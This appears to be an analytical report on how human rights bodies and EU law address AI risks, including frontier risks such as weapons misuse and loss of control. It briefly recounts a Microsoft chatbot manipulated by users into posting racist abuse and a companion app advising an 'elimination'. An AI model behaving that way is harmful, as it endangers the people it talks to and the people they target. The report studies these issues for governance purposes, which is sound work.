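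Desk research is seldom enough for data collection. The team would interview defendants, their lawyers and judges, and would need ways to reach people who distrust officials or have no internet access. If nobody has used the product yet, the team can speak to organisations that represent the people whose rights it is likely to affect. Kernell and Veiberg describe an assessment of Facebook in Sri Lanka that included about two weeks in the country and interviews with around thirty civil society organisations and other experts. They include it as an illustration and do not vouch for its quality.

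The third phase ranks the harms. In *Phase 3* (2020), the chapter on analysis, Kernell and Veiberg divide severity into scope (how many people are affected), scale (how serious the harm is) and irremediability (how hard it is to put right). They suggest rating each from A, the most severe, to C.

| Rating | Scope | Scale | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 20% of the population in the area, or over 50% of an identifiable group | Possible death, or damage to health that greatly reduces the quality or length of life | Difficult or impossible to remedy |
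| B | Over 10% of the population, or 10% to 50% of a group | Loss of basic necessities such as education or livelihood, or harm to priority services or things a group values highly | Possible but not easy to remedy |
| C | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group | Any other harm | Easy to remedy |

The group percentages can change a result. Kernell and Veiberg imagine a platform that harms 0.1% of its users, who make up 25% of a religious minority. The harm would rate below C for scope as a share of all users, but it rates a B as a share of the minority.

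The guidance gives the sentencing algorithm a B for scope because it affects few people overall, but most of them are indigenous. Scale gets an A because defendants cannot challenge the score, which threatens their right to a fair trial. Irremediability gets a B because a court can correct a sentence but cannot restore years of lost family life. Overall, the guidance suggests that the impact might be highly severe. It provides no formula for combining the letters and leaves the result to professional judgement and discussion with the people affected.

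The company is supposed to address all the harms, starting with the most severe. Likelihood matters only when there are several severe potential harms and the company cannot deal with them all at once.

The order of preference in mitigation, the fourth phase, is to avoid the harm, then reduce it, then restore what people have lost, and finally provide a remedy. Compensation alone would not be enough in the courts' case. They could stop using the software or, if they kept it, let defendants see and contest the score, correct the bias against indigenous people and reopen sentences that relied on it.

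In the final phase, the team reports its findings as publicly as participants' safety allows, and the organisation makes named people responsible for each measure. Someone has to revisit the assessment if the use changes, for instance if a parole board adopts the same software.

International standards do not generally require companies to do any of this. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should identify and address the harm it is involved in, but it does not have to do this particular kind of study. The CNCDH wanted French and European law to require one. Its version is shorter, and the organisation using the system would carry it out, in addition to the duties the EU draft already placed on suppliers. The organisation would state its purpose, identify the rights at risk, and explain why the system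 is necessary, suitable and proportionate. The greater the risk, the more widely it would have to consult. Software for managing staff leave would count as a moderate risk, and any system that directly affects people's rights as a high one.

### The British equality duty applied to an algorithm

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020). The Act protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. Councils, government departments, schools, hospitals and regulators have this duty, according to the EHRC's *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*, a notice about later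 guidance.

The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision and does not guarantee an equal result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias by race or sex. Lewis Silkin's *A change is hopefully gonna come* (2022) recounts a similar example from the EHRC's guidance, in which a police force trains such software on an unrepresentative set of suspects' photographs. The EHRC tells public bodies to consider how the duty applies to automated processes, be open about how they use the technology and keep systems under constant review, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *EHRC issues guidance on avoiding discrimination from AI* (2022).

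Suppose a council uses software to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. The first step is to find out whose claims the software selects. The figures below are invented, and the two groups differ in ethnicity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Selected for investigation | 400 (5%) | 240 (12%) |
| Selected, fraud found | 80 | 24 |
| Selected, no fraud found | 320 (4% of the group) | 216 (10.8% of the group) |

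A claimant in group B is 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A (12 ÷ 5). That alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, because fraud might be more common in group B. But investigators find fraud in 20% of the cases selected from group A and only 10% of those from group B, which suggests that the software overestimates the risk in group B. Honest claimants in group B are also much more likely than those in group A to have their payments delayed.

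The council then has to look for the cause and consider alternatives. It might find that the software treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign, and that people in group B move more often because more of them rent. If it removed that factor and ran the software again, the new version might select 440 people from group A (5.5%) and 140 from group B (7%), and find 102 cases of fraud instead of 104. The ratio between the selection rates would fall from 2.4 to about 1.3. If the council knew these figures and kept the old version without a good reason, it could hardly claim to have considered equality properly. It should record its reasoning and repeat the check, since the claimants and the software will change.

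This is a good test of unequal treatment and cheap enough for a council to carry out, but it does not help with a danger that everybody shares. If an attack on the power grid cut off every household in the borough, the rate would be 100% in both groups and the ratio would be one. The equality duty could still affect how the council protected disabled residents in the blackout, but it would not lead anyone to ask whether an AI model had made the attack easier.

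### A known use and identifiable people

Both methods assess what an organisation does with a system. The Danish team needs to know where people will use the product and at what stage, the French assessor starts with a purpose, and the British council compares decisions about its own residents. In each case somebody can identify the people at risk, or at least their group, and an organisation with the power to change its practice.

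The CNCDH came close to making this part of the definition of AI. It thought the term "artificial intelligence" led people to trust or fear software too much, and recommended that public institutions say "Algorithmic Decision Support System" instead. Its complaint was reasonable, but the replacement, like the definition quoted in the Australian report, is an awkward fit for a model that writes essays or computer code.

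Some of the methods apply even when no one makes a decision about a particular person. The CNCDH told assessors to count environmental damage, which has no single victim. Kernell and Veiberg go further by including what they call cumulative impacts, where many small effects combine. One post that falls just short of hate speech may do little damage, but they warn that thousands of such posts in an area of conflict can pass a tipping point and lead to communal violence. The Danish method can therefore assess large harms with many small causes, as long as the assessor can describe the product and how people use it.

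### When a model has no fixed use

A company that trains a large language model might sell access to one customer that builds a tutor for schoolchildren, another that builds a tool for drafting contracts, and a third that tells nobody what it is doing. The first phase of the Danish method is difficult to apply to such a model, because the model can be used anywhere in the world for almost anything that involves text. In the second phase, the team does not know whom to interview, and in the third it has no group from which to calculate a percentage. The CNCDH's questions are no easier to answer, since an assessor cannot say whether a system is necessary for "the task at hand" when there is no particular task.

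One response is to assess each use separately. The school that buys the tutor can study its effects on pupils, and a council that uses the same model to sort complaints can apply the equality duty to the results. This is sensible and will catch many ordinary harms, but not deliberate misuse. The CNCDH's assessment relies on organisations to examine their own purpose in using a system, which someone seeking help with a biological weapon will not do.

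The CNCDH objected to the EU's plan to classify systems as high-risk from a central list, arguing that technology changes faster than regulations and that a list might miss worrying future uses. It wanted to require users to assess the system as well. This is an improvement for an employer buying recruitment software, who knows the workplace better than officials in Brussels do. But when the danger is what a model enables strangers to do, its developer can investigate it better than most users can.

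The Danish guidance gives developers more to do. Kernell and Veiberg describe a company whose software collects social media data, and which sells it to a third party that helps a government watch its opponents. In their view, the company contributed to the harm because it should have foreseen that use. They also tell assessors to ask about possible misuse, whether users have the skill to carry it out, and whether technical barriers would stop them. AI developers ask similar questions when they test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The developer of a general-purpose model could use these questions without knowing every customer's purpose.

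The Danish guidance offers futures thinking as a technique for assessing products that nobody has tried. Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, describes how it works. The team picks a plausible development, works out its direct effects and then the effects of those effects, compares the results with a list of human rights, and looks for ways to prevent the harm. Allison-Hope's example is the spread of driverless cars, which might trap a wanted person inside until the police arrive. A team could apply the same steps to an AI model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and would quickly identify a threat to the right to life. Allison-Hope presents the technique as an aid to an assessment, not a substitute for one. It gives no probabilities, and it depends on somebody thinking of the scenario.

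The remaining safeguard is to reassess when the use changes. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a company that makes video-editing software for commercials and learns that political groups are using it to distort their opponents' messages. The company can then study the problem and change the product. This is a reasonable way to deal with a harm that starts small, but it comes too late if the first unexpected use kills a large number of people.

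### Weapons, human control and the long term

The CNCDH does not mention autonomous weapons, and Kernell and Veiberg do not include them in their list of products and scenarios. The French opinion discusses attacks only as something AI could help prevent. The CNCDH would allow an exception to its ban on remote biometric identification to prevent a serious and imminent threat to life or to "structures, facilities and establishments of vital importance", but it does not discuss whether an attacker might use AI against those facilities.

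Human control gets much more space. The CNCDH borrowed a phrase from France's data protection authority about enabling humans to "keep the upper hand" over AI. In context, it means that a person at the end of an automated process checks the result, understands the software's limits and can disagree with the result without extra paperwork. This is oversight of individual decisions and doesn't address machines escaping human control, which the phrase could suggest on its own.

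The CNCDH came closer in one passage, where it wrote that some machine learning systems can "evolve independently of the intentions of its designers", so that new risks appear after the design stage. A footnote gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse in 2016 after malicious users interacted with it. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, this was a deviation, unpleasant but easy to contain. The same mechanism also matters for more capable systems. The CNCDH used it to argue for continuing supervision but did not ask what would happen if supervision failed.

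The table applies the three questions to all five texts. "Outside its subject" means the text deals with equality, though it may mention other subjects in passing. "Open" means the publisher's description or the English-language coverage is not enough to answer the question.

| Text | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish guidance, 2020 | Absent from the systems and scenarios listed | Absent from the scenarios listed, though smaller misuse is analysed | Absent from the scenarios listed |
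| Equinet report, 2020 | Open | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| CNCDH opinion, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent; a deviation is named |
| Korean guidelines, 2022 | Open | Open | Open |
| EHRC guidance, 2022 | Open | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |

All five texts appeared before ChatGPT, the EHRC's by less than three months, which partly excuses their omission of general-purpose models. The EHRC and Equinet had also chosen a subject that gave them little reason to discuss mass harm. The CNCDH's omission of catastrophic misuse and loss of control is harder to explain, because it described its opinion as general and heard several AI researchers and the official who coordinated France's AI strategy. The opinion gives no reason for the omission. The CNCDH said it intended to focus next on areas including health, education, employment and justice, where the people affected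 are fairly easy to find.

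## Advice after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments began to ask the public how to regulate general-purpose models, so institutions that responded could no longer say that nobody had raised the subject. The Australian Human Rights Commission is a useful case because it made four broad submissions on AI between July 2023 and October 2024, two of them to a government department that asked about these models directly. In 2023 it wrote a good deal about chatbots and disinformation, but in October 2024 it did not answer the department's question about general-purpose models.

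### Twenty questions in June 2023

The Australian government consulted on "safe and responsible AI" from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The consultation's discussion paper had twenty questions. Question 19, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduces in *Mind the Gap*, asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models. A risk-based approach places heavier duties on more dangerous AI. Question 20 asked, among other things, whether the approach should apply to developers, deployers or both.

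Catastrophic risk from AI was in the news at the time. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The Australian Human Rights Commission replied on 26 July with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which runs to 60 pages before the endnotes and makes 47 recommendations. The Commission wrote that it was addressing "several questions" and used them as headings. Question 19 is not among them, but the first question it chose was very open: which risks from AI did Australia's existing regulation fail to cover?

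In its submission, the Commission discussed privacy, neurotechnology, virtual worlds, chatbots, the environment, over-reliance on software, disinformation, employment, algorithmic discrimination and the effects on people with disability. It did not discuss existential or catastrophic risk as such, although catastrophic misuse and loss of control would have been reasonable answers.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and mind control

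The Commission did address general-purpose models, adopting the department's definition of a large language model and examining how such models might affect privacy. Developers gather vast amounts of data to train them, reveal little about where it came from and probably lack permission to use much of it. The Commission feared that someone could match supposedly anonymous data to real people, and that small details from several sources could add up to an intimate profile. It doubted that consent offers much protection, because people keep using services they know to be intrusive. It recommended that the government consider privacy laws that do not rely on individuals to protect themselves.

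The Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations on chatbots came closest to the work of an AI safety institute. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old had obtained advice from Snapchat's chatbot about having sex with a 31-year-old. Replika, a companion app, had advised an Italian journalist to "eliminate" someone who hated artificial intelligence. The Commission asked for robust safeguards, prolonged and intensive testing of those safeguards, and specific regulation to prevent harmful responses.

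This kind of testing could catch a model that helps people make weapons. A tester might ask the chatbot how to culture a dangerous virus, vary the wording over several weeks and record any useful answer. But the Commission wanted the safeguards "to protect users", and this test would protect other people from the user. A company could meet the recommendation in full by testing thoroughly for advice on self-harm and sexual exploitation, without testing for help with viruses.

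The longest discussion of misuse was about disinformation. A Russian "troll farm" reportedly had US$1.25 million a month to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, and the Commission expected language models to make such operations cheaper and faster. It recommended a permanent government taskforce against "cyber-manipulation", with safeguards for freedom of expression. The Commission was evidently willing to treat disinformation as a human rights problem even though it can damage a whole society without harming any identifiable person. The impact assessments and equality checks of 2020 to 2022, by contrast, relied mostly on finding the people at risk.

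The Commission went further in one paragraph on deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings of real people. It warned that a well-timed deepfake could distort decisions in an international crisis, for instance by showing soldiers committing war crimes and so providing an excuse for a violent military response. A war that began this way would cause mass harm, so the passage arguably describes catastrophic misuse. The recommendations that follow are about detecting deepfakes, teaching people to recognise them and reviewing the law. The Commission also mentioned cyberattacks, but as a way to steal personal data, not to cut off power or water.

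The Commission also spent about nine pages on brain-computer interfaces and the "metaverse", a network of virtual worlds, although the department had asked about AI itself. It described an experiment in which a language model reconstructed the gist of a recording from scans of the listener's brain, and another in which researchers stimulated a mouse's brain to make it eat when it did not want to. The Commission speculated about whether such methods might one day be used to control people. It recommended a review of the rules on AI-driven neurotechnology and an independent report on the metaverse.

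In these pages, the Commission discussed a harm that had not yet happened to anybody and raised subjects that the department had not, which weakens two possible excuses for leaving out frontier risk.

It also moved some way towards calling for regulation of developers. In 2021 it had concentrated on organisations that use AI to make decisions. Now it recommended requiring companies that design AI products to build in a way to explain automated decisions. It also suggested that the government require organisations that develop and train AI to carry out human rights impact assessments, which could have applied to the developer of a large language model before anyone had chosen a use for the model. But this suggestion is not among the 47 numbered recommendations. The numbered recommendation on impact assessments applies only to government agencies that use AI in administrative decisions, as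 in 2021.

The Commission wrote that "recent breakthroughs in AI capabilities" had made a right to reasons for automated decisions more pressing. This may well be true, but it did not consider whether the same breakthroughs had created dangers unrelated to decisions about individuals.

### Four risks for the United Nations

On 30 September 2023 the Australian Human Rights Commission responded to a call for papers on global AI governance from the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, who was collecting them for a new advisory body on AI. *Centring Human Rights in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers four risks: privacy, interoperability, automation bias and algorithmic bias. Interoperability here means combining AI with other technologies, and the example is again neurotechnology. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what software suggests instead of checking it.

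To illustrate automation bias, the Commission returned to robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme. It cited the evidence of a mother whose son took his own life hours after learning that he supposedly owed A$2,000. The Commission therefore already linked automated systems to loss of life, but the link was through decisions about individuals.

Much of the text came from the July submission, with one small change. In July the Commission had complained that companies building large language models were reluctant to say what data they trained them on. In September it made the same complaint about companies building "AI products". A reader could still recognise large language models from the description, but the main text no longer names them.

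The Australian Human Rights Commission recommended that the advisory body base its work on human rights, emphasise national regulation over industry self-regulation, and produce guidance to complement binding rules. The Commission wanted those rules to cover the training of AI as well as its use, so that they would apply to developers.

The Commission's paper contained no advice on dangers that cross borders. A national law can protect people from a local employer's recruitment software much better than from a virus that someone abroad designed with the help of a foreign model. The omission is odd in advice on global governance, even though the paper was only a few pages long and the Commission described it as high-level.

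### The commissioner's new name

The September submission also uses a new name for the office that the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed in 2021. The Commission still called it an AI Safety Commissioner in April 2023 and again on 26 July. By 30 September it was using "national AI Commissioner", and it kept the shorter name in both its 2024 submissions. It gave no reason for the change in any of these submissions.

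The Commission may have dropped "safety" from the title because the word had taken on a new meaning. In June 2023 the British government had announced that it would host a summit on AI safety, and the Commission might not have wanted people to confuse its proposal with that agenda. But the change came before the Bletchley summit and before Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, and the Commission may simply have shortened a long title. In October 2024 it asked for an AI Commissioner "as proposed" in 2021 and still wanted the office to educate people about "the safe use of AI".

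The Commission also changed its description of the commissioner's job. In July 2023 it repeated the four functions from its 2021 report. It told the UN that the office would assist "the regulation and development of AI", and told the Senate that it would assist "the broad adoption of AI". In October 2024 it saw a role for the commissioner in law reform, enforcement and community engagement. The descriptions suited their audiences, and none included testing the most capable models.

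### The Senate inquiry, May 2024

The Australian Human Rights Commission made two submissions in 2024, after Australia had formally recognised frontier risk by signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The first, *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), went to a Senate committee examining the opportunities and impacts of AI uptake. Its account of harms begins with a warning that powerful AI may "radically reshape economies and societies" within a decade. It then quotes a UN General Assembly resolution on what could follow from the improper or malicious use of AI, including a greater risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

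That phrase is the submission's closest reference to frontier risk. It could cover a biological attack or an attack on a power grid, but the Commission did not explain it or return to it. The Commission concluded from the resolution that human rights should be central to AI policy, then discussed bias, automation bias, disinformation and the environment. Rating catastrophic misuse as "named" is generous, because the phrase comes from another body's list and does not specify mass harm.

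Disinformation again took up the most space. The Australian Human Rights Commission cited a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, an altered video of a Pakistani candidate urging a boycott of the election, and more than 100 deepfake advertisements impersonating Britain's prime minister. It asked the government to find ways to disrupt such campaigns and to support independent research on them.

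The Commission also described Sora, an OpenAI model that produces video from written instructions. OpenAI had not yet released it to the public and said it was working with experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias. The Commission mentioned such pre-release checks only in connection with misleading and hateful content.

### What the department asked in September 2024

In January 2024 the Australian government reported broad agreement that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a later paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", or duties, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI.

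The department asked for feedback on how its principles for identifying high-risk AI might apply to general-purpose models. It also planned to divide high-risk AI into two categories, one for systems with known or foreseeable uses and one for general-purpose models, as Chambers and Partners' *Australian government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* explains. The department wanted to know whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models or only to those selected by indicators of risk, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*.

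There are two categories because a regulator can judge recruitment software by its use, but needs another measure of danger for a model with no fixed use. Applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model would burden developers of small, harmless ones, but applying them only to some would mean deciding which dangers count and how great a threat to life justifies a legal duty. Engineers cannot make those decisions alone, and a human rights institution could have helped.

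The paper also explained the government's worries about AI risk, and anyone replying could hardly have missed them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that AI was making it easier for unsophisticated attackers to threaten critical infrastructure, and that advances in general-purpose AI presented "a new range of serious AI-related risks". *Mandatory Guardrails*, a web commentary on the consultation, credits it with acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weaponisation. The department also referred to the Bletchley Declaration, the interim scientific report that followed the summit, and the safety commitments of frontier AI developers.

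The department noted that Australia had rules on how companies develop gene technology and nuclear technology, but few on how they develop AI. The Commission had made a similar comparison in July 2023, listing gene technology, aviation, healthcare and energy as fields with their own strict rules. The Commission used the comparison to support a law on facial recognition, while the department applied it to AI in general. The department cited the Commission's July submission, but as a source on bias.

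### The Commission's reply

Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility* that the consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 and that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The Australian Human Rights Commission replied on the consultation's last day with *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), which makes eight recommendations.

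| Subject of the department's paper | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Whether to identify high-risk uses by principles or by a list | Use both, and put hiring, promotion and dismissal on the list |
| Whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models or only some | None |
| The ten guardrails | Amend the second, on managing risk, and the seventh, on challenging decisions |
| Three ways to make the guardrails law | Pass an Artificial Intelligence Act |
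| An independent regulator to monitor and enforce the rules | Create an AI Commissioner who also educates and advises |

In its other recommendations, the Commission called for a preventative, human rights-centred approach to regulation, a category of prohibited uses, and clear timelines. It gave three examples of unacceptable uses: facial recognition in important decisions until a specific law governs it, sexual deepfakes, and social scoring based on mass surveillance. It also noted that the government had still not acted on most of its 38 recommendations from 2021.

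The body knows discrimination law well, and its argument about employment was clear and fairly detailed. Recruitment software may discriminate without anyone intending it to. A rejected applicant who cannot find out how the software assessed her may be unable to prove discrimination, so her legal rights are of little practical use.

The Commission's footnotes did not cite the part of the department's paper on general-purpose models, which starts on page 28. The Commission cited pages 26 and 27 when discussing the choice between principles and lists, and next cited page 49, on the proposed regulator.

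The Australian Human Rights Commission also made no specific comment on the guardrail closest to frontier risk, which would require developers and deployers to test AI models before release and monitor them afterwards. Its amendment to the second guardrail could still have been relevant, because it would have organisations consider human rights when they manage risk and justify any limits that a high-risk product places on those rights. If this duty covered general-purpose models, a developer would have to consider the right to life, and therefore whether its model could help someone commit a massacre. But the rights the Commission mentioned here were privacy and non-discrimination.

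### Britain's equality regulator

The British government's white paper of March 2023 proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles to AI, each within its own remit. Its consultation also asked about "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models. The EHRC warned that the proposed safeguards were inadequate and that regulators would need more money.

In early 2024 ministers asked regulators how they would use their existing powers to deal with AI. The EHRC published its approach that April. Its priorities followed from its powers under the Equality Act and included recruitment, police use of facial recognition, and people excluded by digital services. Because ministers had asked about existing powers, these priorities are weak evidence of what the EHRC thought about frontier risk. Its position on the three questions remains unclear for both years.

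### Which silences have an explanation

The table applies the three questions to the four Australian submissions.

| Submission | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, July 2023 | Subject of recommendations, on chatbots | At most named, in a passage on deepfakes and war | Absent |
| UN advisory body, September 2023 | At most named, through a complaint about training data | Absent | Absent |
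| Senate inquiry, May 2024 | Analysed, as a source of disinformation and pollution | At most named, in a quotation | Absent |
| Mandatory guardrails, October 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The newness of the technology does not explain any of these gaps. The Commission's two 2023 submissions came before the Bletchley summit, which slightly excuses their omission of catastrophe and loss of control, but the public debate about extinction had already begun when the Commission wrote them.

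The Senate inquiry did not ask specifically about disasters, which helps explain what the Commission's submission covered. An inquiry into the uptake of AI naturally attracts evidence about employers, voters and electricity, although the term "impacts" was broad enough to include a disaster. This explanation is weaker for the submission to the UN, whose call for papers concerned global governance in general and left the Commission free to choose its subjects. The reasons for its choice are unknown.

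In October 2024 the department asked about general-purpose models, and the Commission did not answer that question. It had also left question 19 unanswered in July 2023, but it said then that it was answering only some of the questions. It gave no such notice in 2024. Its 2024 reply referred several times to the July 2023 submission, which had not answered the question either.

The four submissions contain no sign that the Commission had considered frontier risk and rejected it. The Commission did not call the danger speculative or argue that long-term risk distracts from present harm. It came closest in its October reply, when it urged the government to deal with "specific examples of harm" without waiting for an AI Act. It was objecting to slow legislation there rather than assessing catastrophic risk, and it cited the new offence of sharing sexual deepfakes as the sort of reform that should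 not wait.

The Commission wrote less about general-purpose models as the government's interest in them grew. Length explains part of this, since the July submission was many times longer than the October one. Even so, the October submission left out one of the department's two categories of high-risk AI.

### Whether expertise is a good enough reason

The Commission could say that a public body should answer only questions within its competence. It has no laboratory and cannot measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. A confident but mistaken opinion about virology could damage the credibility an NHRI depends on. The Commission had a month to reply and could reasonably expect some other respondents to know more about the most capable models.

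But the Commission went outside its expertise on other subjects. It discussed brain implants in mice and repeated an estimate that training one language model emits about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide. It relied on other people's research for these subjects, as any rights institution must, and it could have done the same for biological weapons or loss of control, starting with the interim scientific report that the department had cited.

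The Reserve Bank of Australia, which is also not an expert body on frontier AI, made no specific recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but it asked for clarity on several points, including the department's explanation of general-purpose AI. The bank may have had a practical interest in knowing which of its own systems the rules would cover. Even so, its response shows that a respondent can comment on this part of the proposal paper without proposing an answer.

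The department's question was also partly about human rights. Specialists have to determine which models are dangerous, but a rights institution can say what the state owes to people whose lives those models might endanger. The Commission would have needed no technical expertise to ask, in one sentence, for the guardrails to cover any general-purpose model that poses a credible threat to life. It could have left specialists to identify those models. Such a request might not have changed the government's plans, and the detailed advice on recruitment was probably more useful to officials.

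## How European law divided the supervision of AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides the supervision of AI between national authorities and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. National authorities supervise most systems that make or inform decisions about people, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask those authorities for documents and tests under Article 77. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, including models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in June 2024, and a regulation amended several parts of it, including Article 77, in July 2026.

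### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Most duties in the Act depend on what an AI system is for. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and the running of critical infrastructure. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data and keep technical documentation. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties. A market surveillance authority in each country checks that both comply, as similar authorities already do for toys and machinery.

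General-purpose models have their own chapter in the AI Act because they have no fixed use. Under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chapter applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including developers outside the EU. All must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model developers a year later.

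The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### An Article 77 request, step by step

Suppose a disabled woman in Dublin applies for several jobs with a supermarket chain, and its recruitment software ranks her near the bottom every time. She complains to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), which is both an NHRI and an equality body.

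IHREC must first show that it needs the documents for its mandate, which is easy here because job discrimination in Ireland is part of its ordinary work.

IHREC then asks the market surveillance authority for the documents, such as the developer's record of how the software performed for disabled applicants. The amended text, shown beside the old one on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page, entitles IHREC to receive them in accessible language and a machine-readable format. If the authority does not have them, it must get them from the developer or the supermarket "without undue delay", though the law does not specify a number of days.

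IHREC must keep the information it receives confidential. Access is harder when the software belongs to the police or to border or asylum authorities. Disclosure may then require prior consultation with the authority that supplied the information and the one that uses the system, according to a Greek study, *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ* (Gyftokosta, 2025).

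If the documents do not settle whether anyone broke the law, IHREC can make a reasoned request for tests. The market surveillance authority organises them within a reasonable time and with IHREC's "close involvement". A tester might submit pairs of applications that differ only in a long gap for medical treatment, and compare the rankings. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government, gives examples of missing information that should justify testing, including where the data came from and error rates for protected groups. IHREC also argued that documents its staff cannot understand are insufficient by definition.

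Article 77 gives IHREC no power to fine the developer or order the software off the market. IHREC would have to use its existing powers under Irish equality law, though with better evidence. It did not ask for more powers, and its letter warned against giving the impression that bodies like itself would take on general powers to enforce the AI Act.

For now the request would probably produce very little. Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed the duty to keep technical documentation for recruitment software until December 2027.

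Market surveillance authorities must also pass some information to the rights bodies. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73(7) requires the authorities to tell the rights bodies only about breaches of fundamental rights law. The Act lists deaths separately from these breaches, although the right to life is a fundamental right. If an AI system contributed to a fatal failure of the power grid, the authority would have no duty under Article 73(7) to inform the national human rights institution unless the incident also counted as a breach of fundamental rights law.

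### Where the request stops

If the recruitment software is built on a large language model, how much IHREC could do depends on who made the model and what IHREC is worried about.

If the software company bought access to another firm's model, the Irish market surveillance authority still supervises the software, and IHREC can ask for its documents as before. Only the Commission supervises the model. A market surveillance authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the software complies. IHREC cannot make this request itself, though it might eventually benefit from one.

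If one company made both the model and the software, the AI Office supervises the software too. The amending regulation, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), extended this rule to models and systems from different companies in the same corporate group. The rule has exceptions, including AI in critical infrastructure, in the courts and in products such as medical devices. The supermarket would remain under Irish supervision, since it only uses the software. IHREC would presumably send its request about the developer to the AI Office, which acts as a market surveillance authority for these systems. An Irish authority that suspected the developer of an infringement could ask the AI Office to act and would get an answer within four months. The regulation gives that right to market surveillance authorities and does not mention rights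 bodies, although the AI Office can also act on complaints.

Suppose IHREC is concerned that a new model could teach a novice to culture a dangerous virus. The original Article 77 would not have helped, because it covered only the high-risk systems in Annex III. The amended paragraph on documents no longer has that limit, so IHREC could argue that it now covers documents about models. But IHREC must obtain them from the "relevant market surveillance authority", and national authorities do not supervise models, while the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for systems. IHREC would also have to show that its mandate required the documents. Even if it won on both points, it could still request tests only of a high-risk AI system, so it could not have the model tested for this ability.

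The Act gives other outsiders a formal way to raise concerns about models. A company that builds products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat on a forum that advises the Commission. A national rights institution can write to the AI Office but has no special standing to do so.

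### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk with three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the Commission can designate other models.

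Fundamental rights are therefore part of the definition, on the same footing as public security. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, ranks them differently. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Stix and colleagues point out that including loss of control commits developers to assessing and mitigating that risk.

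When a developer looks for other systemic risks, it has to consider a broader list that includes effects on fundamental rights, such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. It has to assess these as fully as the four named risks only if it decides they are systemic. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination beside weapons and loss of control, but by the third, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider.

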